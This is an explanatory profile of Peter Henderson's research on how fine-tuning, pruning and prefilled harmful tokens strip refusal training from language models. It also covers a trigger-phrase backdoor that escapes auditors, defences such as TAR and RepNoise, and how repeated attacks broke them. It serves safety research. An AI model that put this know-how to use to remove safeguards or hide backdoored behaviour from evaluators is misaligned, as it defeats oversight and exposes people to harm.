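# Peter Henderson on durable safeguards, open-weight models and AI liability law

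## Henderson's career and how fine-tuning undoes safety training

Peter Henderson is an assistant professor at Princeton University, with appointments in computer science and the School of Public and International Affairs. He runs a research group called the Polaris Lab and works on AI safety and AI law. Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who can change a model afterwards can often undo that training quickly and cheaply. Much of Henderson's safety research concerns this problem.

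Henderson began as a software engineer. He worked at Amazon's Alexa and Amazon Web Services before taking a master's degree at McGill University in Montreal, according to Karen Rouse's announcement of his appointment, written for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. At McGill he studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) asked whether anyone could reproduce the field's published results. They ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance choices. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a standard statistical test treated them as coming from different distributions (p = 0.0016). A researcher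 could have labelled one group "new method" and the other "old method" and published an improvement that did not exist. Using five runs or fewer was normal at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson's team reviewed did so, including their own.

Henderson's interest in civil rights then led him to study law at Stanford while pursuing a doctorate in computer science. He received both degrees in 2023, according to Princeton University's *Peter Henderson* page. As a student, he represented prisoners serving long sentences for minor crimes and worked inside the Internal Revenue Service, studying its use of machine learning in tax audits. He also worked at the California Supreme Court. He joined Princeton in January 2024. He also co-wrote papers that proposed a standard for reporting machine learning's carbon emissions, surveyed the ethical problems of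 dialogue systems, and introduced two tests of legal reasoning, CaseHOLD and LegalBench.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safety training

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed code that does arithmetic with them. Henderson and his co-authors ran most of the experiments below on the small version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, which has about 7 billion weights. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

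Training sets a model's weights. The developer first runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model will continue almost any text plausibly, including a request for help with a crime. In safety training, which comes afterwards, the developer gives the model examples of refusals to imitate and uses ratings of the model's own answers to make the preferred kind more likely.

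Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. For each example answer, the training program calculates which direction to adjust every weight to make that answer more probable, then makes a small adjustment. One round of this is called a gradient step. Safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning. Its effects are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and nothing prevents further training from changing them.

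Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it. Some companies that keep their weights private sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model on them and gives the customer access to the altered model.

### Ten examples, twenty cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) attacked Llama 2 by fine-tuning it directly and GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's paid service. Henderson was one of the paper's two supervising authors. Before and after fine-tuning, the team gave each model 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

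| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 (7B), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedience" examples with no harmful content (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| A harmless set of general instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Another harmless set of general instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

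Fine-tuning on the ten examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five gradient steps on Llama 2. Developers had used thousands or millions of data points to train the models to refuse harmful requests. The fine-tuned models also answered kinds of harmful requests that were not in the fine-tuning examples.

The "obedience" row is the worrying one for a company that screens its customers' data, because no filter the researchers tried flagged any of the ten examples. The researchers wrote these as short conversations in which the model adopts a perfectly obedient persona and carries out innocent chores. Even with openly harmful requests, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100, although GPT-4, used as a judge, caught all 100.

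The harmless rows describe customers who meant no harm. Qi and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the damage without choosing between them. The model may overwrite what it learned earlier when it learns something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Or training that rewards only helpfulness may make the model less likely to refuse, since the two aims were already in tension.

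They also tried to limit the damage by adding 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful ones. This cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the rate before the attack. Testing a model after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behavior. The team trained one model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave harmful responses to 4.2% of the ordinary test requests and 63.3% with the phrase added, so an auditor who didn't know the phrase would have passed it.

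Both models are long out of date, but newer models have the same weakness. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, describes a May 2026 test in which the FT removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without fine-tuning. The developer of the software it used said he had done the same to Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

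### Which harmless examples do the damage

If harmless data can break a model's refusals, some of it presumably does more harm than the rest. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tried to identify the most harmful examples. They ranked the examples in two public instruction sets by their similarity to a handful of openly harmful ones, comparing either the model's internal state on each example or the direction in which each example would push the weights. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 100 top-ranked examples and tested it with 520 harmful requests.

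In the larger of the two results, the model gave harmful answers 13% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 random examples and 71% after fine-tuning on 100 carefully selected innocuous ones. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples produced a similar rate, 65.8%. The examples selected using the small Llama 2 also damaged other models, though less reliably. Compared with 100 random examples, they raised the rate of harmful answers from 25.9% to 57.0% on Llama 3 (8B) and from 34.2% to 49.3% on Google's Gemma (7B).

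The selected examples were full of lists and arithmetic. To test whether the format itself mattered, the authors took 100 random examples and rewrote only the answers, as lists. The harmful share rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is the most convincing experiment in the paper because it changes the layout and keeps the subject matter the same. Random maths questions produced a similar share, 56.3%.

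The ranking is less reliable as a practical screening tool. On a set of school maths problems, the examples that the version based on internal states ranked as safest did more damage (47.3%) than those it ranked as most dangerous (18.3%). The version based on weight updates did better. Its safest hundred examples led to 19.4% harmful answers, compared with 41.0% for a random hundred, but they also taught the model less maths. Accuracy rose from 18.4% to 19.2% with them, and to 21.0% with the random hundred.

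Fine-tuning a model on numbered lists can make it more willing to help with a crime. The researchers guessed that this happens because the lists change how its answers begin. A model that has just learned to open with "1." is less likely to open with "I'm sorry".

### A small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that refusal depends on in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored every weight by how much the model's predictions would shift if that weight were zero, once on a set of refusals and once on ordinary instructions. They counted weights as critical to safety if they scored high on refusals and low on ordinary instructions.

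These came to about 3% of the total. When the researchers set them to zero, the share of harmful requests that got through rose from nothing to over 90%, while average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. The researchers call this a mild loss, but random guessing would score about 38% on those tests, so a model scoring just above 50% has lost a fair part of its ability. Removing mathematical components called ranks from each block of weights did less damage to accuracy. Each block in the smaller model has 4,096 ranks, and removing fewer than 100 of them (about 2.5%) destroyed most refusals, in one case with no measurable loss of accuracy.

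Freezing the weights most important for safety during fine-tuning did little to protect the model. With 50 or 100 harmless examples, freezing almost half of the model's weights, starting with the most safety-critical, made no difference, and the model still complied with 91% to 94% of harmful requests. Freezing two-thirds lowered that only to between 85% and 89%. The defence helped noticeably only when the fine-tuning set had ten examples. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning builds new routes around the old refusal mechanism, which is easy when the mechanism is so small. If so, locating the mechanism helps developers see how fragile it is but doesn't help them much in protecting it.

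### Why refusal is only a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed a single explanation for most of these failures. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the model's later behaviour roughly as it was.

Take a person who asks how to break into a house. Call the request $x$ and a harmful answer $h$, with $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ everything after. The probability that the model gives this answer is

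$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that a base model has a 0.7 chance of starting a harmful answer and a 0.9 chance of continuing once it has started. The chance of both is 0.63. If safety training lowers only the first chance, from 0.7 to 0.001, the product falls to 0.0009. The model now begins "I cannot fulfill your request" practically every time and passes its safety tests. But its chance of continuing a harmful answer is still 0.9, so anyone who can get the first words of one in place by some other means is dealing with something close to the original base model.

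Training stops at this shortcut for two reasons. People who write sample refusals put the refusal first, so the samples don't show a model starting a harmful answer and then stopping. And when developers rate a model's own answers, those answers already open with a refusal, so harmful continuations almost never come up and training never penalises them.

The evidence for the shortcut is good, at least for the models of that period. Llama 2's chat version began its responses to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then took base models with no safety training and started their answers for them with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama 2's base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma's, so a few words of apology had nearly the same effect as safety training. When the researchers instead supplied the first five tokens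 of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens 57.0%.

This also explains why fine-tuning works so fast. Each nudge is larger when the model finds the example's next token less probable. Safety training has made the opening of a harmful answer extremely improbable, so the largest nudges occur at the tokens the refusal depends on. In one attack with 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

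Harmless data seems to work the same way. A chat model has learned to open helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the examples for a business task usually start with the answer. This mismatch causes large updates at the first tokens, and Qi and colleagues suspect that these remove the refusal openings as a side effect. The timing is consistent with this. On two harmless tasks, the first ten gradient steps raised harmful answers to 13.6% and 22.1%, and the full run of more than 600 steps raised them only slightly further, to 14.9% and 25.5%. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but it is more specific than "catastrophic forgetting" and would account for the lists.

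### Two remedies

The first remedy trains the model to recover after it has started a harmful answer. Each training example consists of a harmful request, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. Such examples don't turn up in ordinary training data because the text reads oddly. The researchers also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

The method made the model much more resistant to attacks that leave its weights unchanged. When attackers supplied forty harmful tokens, the rate of harmful answers fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Against an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the request, the rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the team's own test, a much smaller improvement. General quality declined slightly, with judges preferring the model's answers to a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The team could apply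 the method only after Meta had finished its safety training, so it is unknown how well it would work if used from the start.

The other remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the example answer and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The researchers replaced this with

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\, \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right].$$

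Here $D$ is the fine-tuning data, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta_t$ is a number that sets how strictly training protects position $t$. The formula is easier to read through its effect on each nudge, which is the ordinary nudge multiplied by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

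At the start the two models are identical, so the logarithm is zero, $w_t$ equals 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the new model makes a token more likely than the old one did, $w_t$ shrinks. The team set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. When a token has become ten times as likely, the nudge falls to about 2% of its normal size where $\beta_t$ is 2, and to about 89% where it is 0.1. Training can therefore still change the rest of the answer while the opening stays nearly fixed.

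The table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama 2 after various kinds of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning on | No remedy | After recovery training | With the protective objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| "Obedience" examples | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% |
| Harmful examples with a secret phrase (phrase used) | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% |

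Recovery training protects well against accidental loss of safety training but poorly against deliberate attacks. The protective objective does far better against these attacks and has little effect on two of three useful tasks. On the third, school maths, accuracy after fine-tuning was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The objective needs careful tuning, however. Using the strict setting at every position cut maths accuracy to 2.1%, while using the loose setting everywhere let the attack with harmful examples succeed 86.2% of the time. Without a gradual start to training, the obedience attack's success rate rose back to 69.6%.

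The main limitation of this objective is that it protects a model only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses it. A company that sells fine-tuning can impose it on customers, which is the use the paper recommends, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune in the ordinary way. For open-weight models, the protection would have to be in the weights themselves, which is the aim of the durable safeguards that Henderson and others went on to build and test.

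Later researchers have taken up the idea of depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used safety training in stages and suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as a standard method did, with most of that advantage persisting between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer, when that state is read at the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Refusal may therefore be shallow in what a model writes, even though the information needed to refuse is still present later in the answer.

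### Measuring refusal

The percentages in these studies are hard to compare. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the reply lacked a stock refusal phrase. He and colleagues used both that test and an AI judge, and the attack success rate for the same fine-tuned models was 94.6% by the phrase test and 71.0% by the judge. Training settings matter as much as the choice of test. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the same collection of school maths problems produced 41% harmful answers in He and colleagues' experiments and 3.3% in those of Qi and colleagues, who used more of the data, different settings and a different test.

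Henderson also co-authored *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which tried to make safety testing more reliable. The researchers sorted the requests in ten earlier test sets by topic and found uneven coverage, with about a third as many requests on self-harm as on fraud. Their own set has 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics. They rephrased every request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasion, simple codes and other languages, which adds 8,800 more.

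Each answer counts as either a refusal or a fulfilment, based only on its content. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this" but then helps is a fulfilment, while one that opens with "Sure" but offers nothing useful is a refusal. This rule suits the few-tokens problem because it ignores the opening words, which safety training changes most. To apply it efficiently, the team collected more than 7,000 human judgments and trained a small model on them. The model agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as GPT-4-class judges did.

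Of the more than 50 models tested, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 refused most often, while the Mistral models of the time complied far more often. Rephrasing the requests changed the results noticeably, especially in less common languages. Nearly all models refused to write harassment, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice. Whether models should refuse to give legal advice is debatable, and the benchmark leaves users to decide which topics they care about.

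Somebody might want any of the 440 requests refused, so a model that refused them all would get a perfect score. Newer measures are designed to correct this. *Toward a safer future*, an index Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026, combines four public tests with one of its own and gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

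## Building and testing safeguards that survive modification

Developers who publish a model's weights lose control of the copies. Anyone running a copy can delete the few lines of code that call a safety filter, and the developer can't see their prompts.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson began working on safeguards built into a model's weights as a doctoral student, about a year before the fine-tuning attacks on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed training a model so that it would be hard to adapt to a chosen harmful task but would still do a wanted task well. They hoped to make misuse require so much data, computing power and skill that an adversary might as well start from an untrained model, though they did not expect to make it impossible.

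For an adversary with only $n$ examples, they measured the head start that the released model gives:

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}(\theta) = \max_{f}\,\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f}\,\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big).$$

$\theta$ stands for the released weights, $\theta^{r}$ for random weights, $D_n$ for the adversary's examples, $f$ for a fine-tuning method and $\mathcal{M}$ for the score on the harmful task after fine-tuning. If the difference is zero or less, the adversary gains nothing by using the released model.

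The training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, repeats four steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the harmful task for a few steps, as an adversary would. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure the copy's error on the harmful task as the fine-tuning proceeds.
3. Measure the original model's error on the wanted task.
4. Adjust the original's weights to increase the error from step 2 and reduce the error from step 3. This is the outer loop.

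In symbols, the adjustment is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\ell^{d} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\ell^{h}_{k}\Big),$$

where $\ell^{d}$ is the error on the wanted task, $\ell^{h}_{k}$ the error on the harmful task after $k$ of the adversary's $K$ steps, and $\eta$ the size of the adjustment. The imitation adversary also gets better as training goes on, because the program tunes its learning rate and final layer to help it succeed. It can recalibrate its answers too. Otherwise the model could learn to get every two-way question wrong, and a real adversary would only need to reverse the answers.

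The team tested this on short professional biographies, with identifying the person's profession as the desired task and identifying their gender as the blocked one. They first replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because an untrained model could otherwise learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. They then simulated an adversary, tuning the attack over 50 trials and repeating the search six times with different seeds and data.

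The blocked model ended up about as good at identifying gender as one that started from random weights, however many examples the adversary had. An older method, which strips out information about the task without imitating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect. Imitating 16 steps of fine-tuning during training was enough to hold off an adversary who took up to 1,000. The blocked model still learned to identify professions well, though the blocking process had also trained it on that task.

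The experiment was very small, using one pair of tasks and BERT-tiny, a model with about 4 million weights, compared with 7 billion for the smallest Llama 2. The method would also require a developer to know the harmful task in advance and collect data on it. Henderson and colleagues warned against overconfidence and left stronger adversaries for later work, including those that use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights an attacker trains without changing the original ones. Adapters later defeated a much larger defence built on the same idea.

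### Accidents and attackers

Whether a safeguard works depends on who is trying to remove it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Henderson co-wrote, distinguishes safety from security, which people often conflate. Safety work has mostly dealt with accidents, where it makes sense to find common failures and make them rarer. Security work assumes an attacker who looks for rare ones. An attacker who knows about a fault may be able to trigger it every time, even if ordinary users would trigger it only once in a million uses.

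Let $h(a(\theta))$ be the harm a model $\theta$ does after modification $a$. An average-case designer tries to lower $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[h(a(\theta))]$, where $P$ is the distribution of modifications that ordinary users make. A worst-case designer tries to lower $\max_{a\in A} h(a(\theta))$, where $A$ is the set of modifications an attacker could make. A safeguard can do well on the first and badly on the second. Refusal training, for example, makes accidental harm rarer, but a determined user can get around it. Developers at the time paid much less attention to attackers than to accidental harm. Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" in Meta's report on Llama 2 and five of "security", none of which referred to attacks on the model.

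Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied this distinction to open-weight models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which had Henderson as a senior author and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it or if removing it that way is significantly harder. Because the set $A$ is enormous for an open-weight model, a developer must either test against all of it or say which part the safeguard covers. Makers of safes do the latter. Buyers know that a TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

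### RepNoise and TAR

Representation Noising, or RepNoise, was one of two defences from 2024 that tried to make safeguards durable in full-sized chat models. Each layer of a language model encodes text as lists of numbers, called representations, which later layers work from. Domenic Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise to make the representations of harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer, so that fine-tuning could not use them to make the model produce harmful answers. They reported that a protected Llama 2 still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break the defence.

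Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. Their main version tries to take knowledge useful for weapons out of a model. It starts in much the same way as RepNoise, by pushing the representations of hazardous text towards random vectors. Then it imitates attackers, as Henderson's method did, and solves

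$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term measures how well the imitated attacks $a$ succeed, and the second measures how far the model has drifted from its normal behaviour on harmless text. The two $\lambda$s set the relative weight of the two terms.

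The main change is in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$. Henderson's team had tried to maximise the adversary's error. Tamirisa and colleagues found that on a large model this made the error rise sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fall. They instead trained the model to leave the attacker's copy as uncertain as possible about each next token, and the effect eventually lasted throughout the simulated attack.

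They tested TAR on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge but don't contain any. Llama 3 (8B) scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. TAR lowered that to 28.1%, and guessing would give 25%. After a range of fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model's average score was 35.2%, compared with 61% to 66% for four other methods. A second version, meant to protect refusals, was much less effective. Attacks on it succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

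### Running the attacks again

Qi and colleagues took the protected models that the two teams had released and repeated the teams' own tests. They kept to fine-tuning, the only kind of attack that either team claimed its defence could resist.

RepNoise's original test code did not shuffle the fine-tuning data, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times with different seeds. The published result fell within the range they found. But at two of the three training speeds they tested, the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

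Qi and colleagues found the same with TAR. The protected model started at about 25% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. TAR's developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, the best run of each passed 60%, close to the original Llama 3's score. Henderson's early work on reinforcement learning had already shown that a few runs can mislead, and here they made the defence look stronger than it was. An attacker needs only one success, and an attack that works three times in ten has an 83% chance of working at least once in five tries.

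TAR's resistance seems to have come largely from an unintended effect of training. The first few steps of an attack produced updates so large that they wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. Attacks that kept those early steps stable reliably recovered the knowledge. TAR's developers had changed Henderson's objective specifically to avoid a defence that worked only at the start of an attack.

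### What the protection cost

TAR also damaged the model. The table gives percentages from Qi and colleagues for Llama 3 (8B) before and after TAR, with no attack.

| Test | Original | TAR, first release | TAR, revised release |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| Unsafe requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

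TAR's developers had used MMLU to check that the model kept its ordinary abilities, and its score there fell by about 11 points. Its score on school maths fell almost to zero, because it often wrote nonsense. The model also became more willing to answer other kinds of harmful request.

TAR's developers published the revised release after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. The developers had found biology text in the material that training was supposed to preserve, and they removed it. This fixed one weakness. The first release had scored above 45% on the hazardous-biology questions when testers used Llama's usual chat format and read the whole answer, while the revised one stayed near chance. But the revised model was much worse at harmless biology, and often replied with gibberish to questions like "What is microbiology?" The attacks that brought accuracy on the hazardous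 questions back above 60% were on this revised release.

### What an average over 28 attacks hides

TAR's developers originally reported the average result of tests against 28 adversaries. Twenty of these used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology data, with different settings. Only two used adapters, and both bypassed the safeguard.

Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 27% and two bring it back to 65%. The average is only 29.7%, but an attacker would choose one of the two that work. An average over attacks is informative only if real attackers pick their methods in the same proportions as the testers did, and there is no reason to think they do.

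Qi and colleagues recommended that developers state which modifications a safeguard should withstand and test it with attacks designed to defeat it. They also wanted standard tests, repeated with different random seeds and scored on several measures of harm and usefulness. Overstated claims about a safeguard could mislead a developer deciding whether to release weights, or a court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

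Qi, Henderson and their colleagues credited the developers of both defences with early progress and clearly stated threat models, and said that the methods might still make things harder for some attackers and might improve. They had checked their re-implementations with both teams. In a revised version of their paper, TAR's developers thanked Henderson and his co-authors, claimed resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning and reported on 26 adversaries. Qi and colleagues had quoted a claim of 5,000 steps.

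### A standard test

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who have no connection to Henderson's lab, have since built *TamperBench*, a test much like the one his group asked for. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, searching for the most damaging settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and usefully the model complied.

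Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Five of the 21 had extra defences, but most of these made little difference. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test, before any attack, from 0.45 to about 0.18. The team then applied seven published defences, and none withstood the full set of attacks without ruining the model. Early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights suggest that size doesn't help.

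Some defences did better against a weaker attack, in which only a small share of the fine-tuning data was harmful. With careful tuning, one called Booster cut the score of Alibaba's Qwen3 (8B) from 0.56 to 0.07, but it cut a Llama 3 base model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. This protection is useful against accidents and careless customers, but an attacker who has the weights would use more harmful data.

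Even this test may overstate how well the defences work, because some attacks take less effort than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined attacks that need no training and work through the model's instructions or internal representations. The attacks sharply increased harmful answers in three models, including one with a "self-destructive" safeguard.

### Knowledge that comes back

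The durability paper's most important result may be its evidence that these defences leave harmful information in the model. RepNoise's developers said that it removed such information, and TAR's developers described their method as unlearning. Qi and colleagues tested these claims by fine-tuning the protected models on data that contained none of the supposedly missing material. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text its developers had meant it to retain restored most of its score on hazardous biology.

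A model cannot relearn facts from text that doesn't contain them, so the training must have left the facts in the weights and only made them hard to reach. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), a group that included Henderson, found much the same for other unlearning methods in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods.

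An alternative is never to teach the model the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 papers on hazardous biology and flagged training documents that contained at least two of them. Fewer than 10% of documents were flagged. The stricter version of the filter removed all of these. In the looser version, a small model read the flagged documents during the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

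They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which had undone RepNoise and TAR, did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

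O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they used stricter versions of the test. This weakens one piece of evidence against TAR, since the first release's 45% score in chat format might not reflect any knowledge of biology. The recovery to over 60% is harder to explain by answer length alone.

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool. A second defence that scrambles the model's handling of such text blocked this, but supplying the information and also fine-tuning the model defeated every defence the researchers tested. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the problem as unsolved. Filtering also seems to work for specialised facts but not for general behaviour. Removing toxic text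 from the training data doesn't reliably stop a model from being toxic, probably because being toxic takes no special knowledge. Developers have to filter before training, so the method can't help with models that are already public.

### Whether a few hundred dollars is a barrier

The longest attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which costs $100 to $200 at typical rental prices. People disagree about whether resisting an attack of that size counts as protection.

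O'Brien and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. The method also falls far short of the standard in *Self-Destructing Models*, under which an adversary should do no better than by starting from scratch. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Computing gets cheaper every year, and only one person has to pay for an attack, because they can then post the altered model for everyone else. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025), one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

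However, the $200 attack had not broken the filtered models when the test ended, so breaking them that way would cost more, though nobody knows how much more. Data may also cost far more than computing. The WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues think a good fine-tuning set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert time. They add that if the attacker can simply look up the information and paste it in, the model isn't contributing much.

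The argument about data is the stronger of the two, but it is still a guess, because nobody has measured how much hazardous text an attacker would need or how good that text would have to be. Filtering protects well against accidents, since ordinary fine-tuning doesn't undo it. Against a capable attacker, its strength may depend on how scarce the real hazardous material is, which the model's developer has little control over.

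## His position on releasing open-weight models

No safeguard yet stops a capable attacker from modifying a downloaded model, so a developer who publishes weights must assume some people will remove the protections. Whether this justifies withholding the weights depends on what those people could do without the model. Henderson has mostly addressed this question in large groups. He was one of 25 people who wrote a paper on the effects of open release, one of 23 who proposed legal protection for outside testers, and one of 22 who listed the unsolved technical problems. His own lab led a smaller study of hacking ability, and he wrote a post on fair evaluation under his own name.

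### What open release changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways an open-weight model differs from one its developer keeps private. More people can get it, and they can change it more freely. They can run it on their own computers, so a hospital, for example, doesn't have to send patient records to another company. The developer can't take the model back, and can't see or block what people do with it.

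The paper describes the benefits of these properties and notes limits to most of them. Users can decide for themselves what a model should refuse. Businesses can adapt a model to private data, although open developers rarely see the user feedback that helps closed companies improve. Smaller firms can build on Llama 2 without paying for its training, which would have cost about $6 million in rented computing, but open release does little to reduce concentration in the chip market. Auditors can examine the weights, but the weights don't show what data the developer used. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that hardly anyone had measured the economic benefits.

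The benefit to research has better support. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed published papers. It found that most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights, while researchers using closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. Henderson could not have studied which weights control refusal without access to them.

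### Marginal risk, step by step

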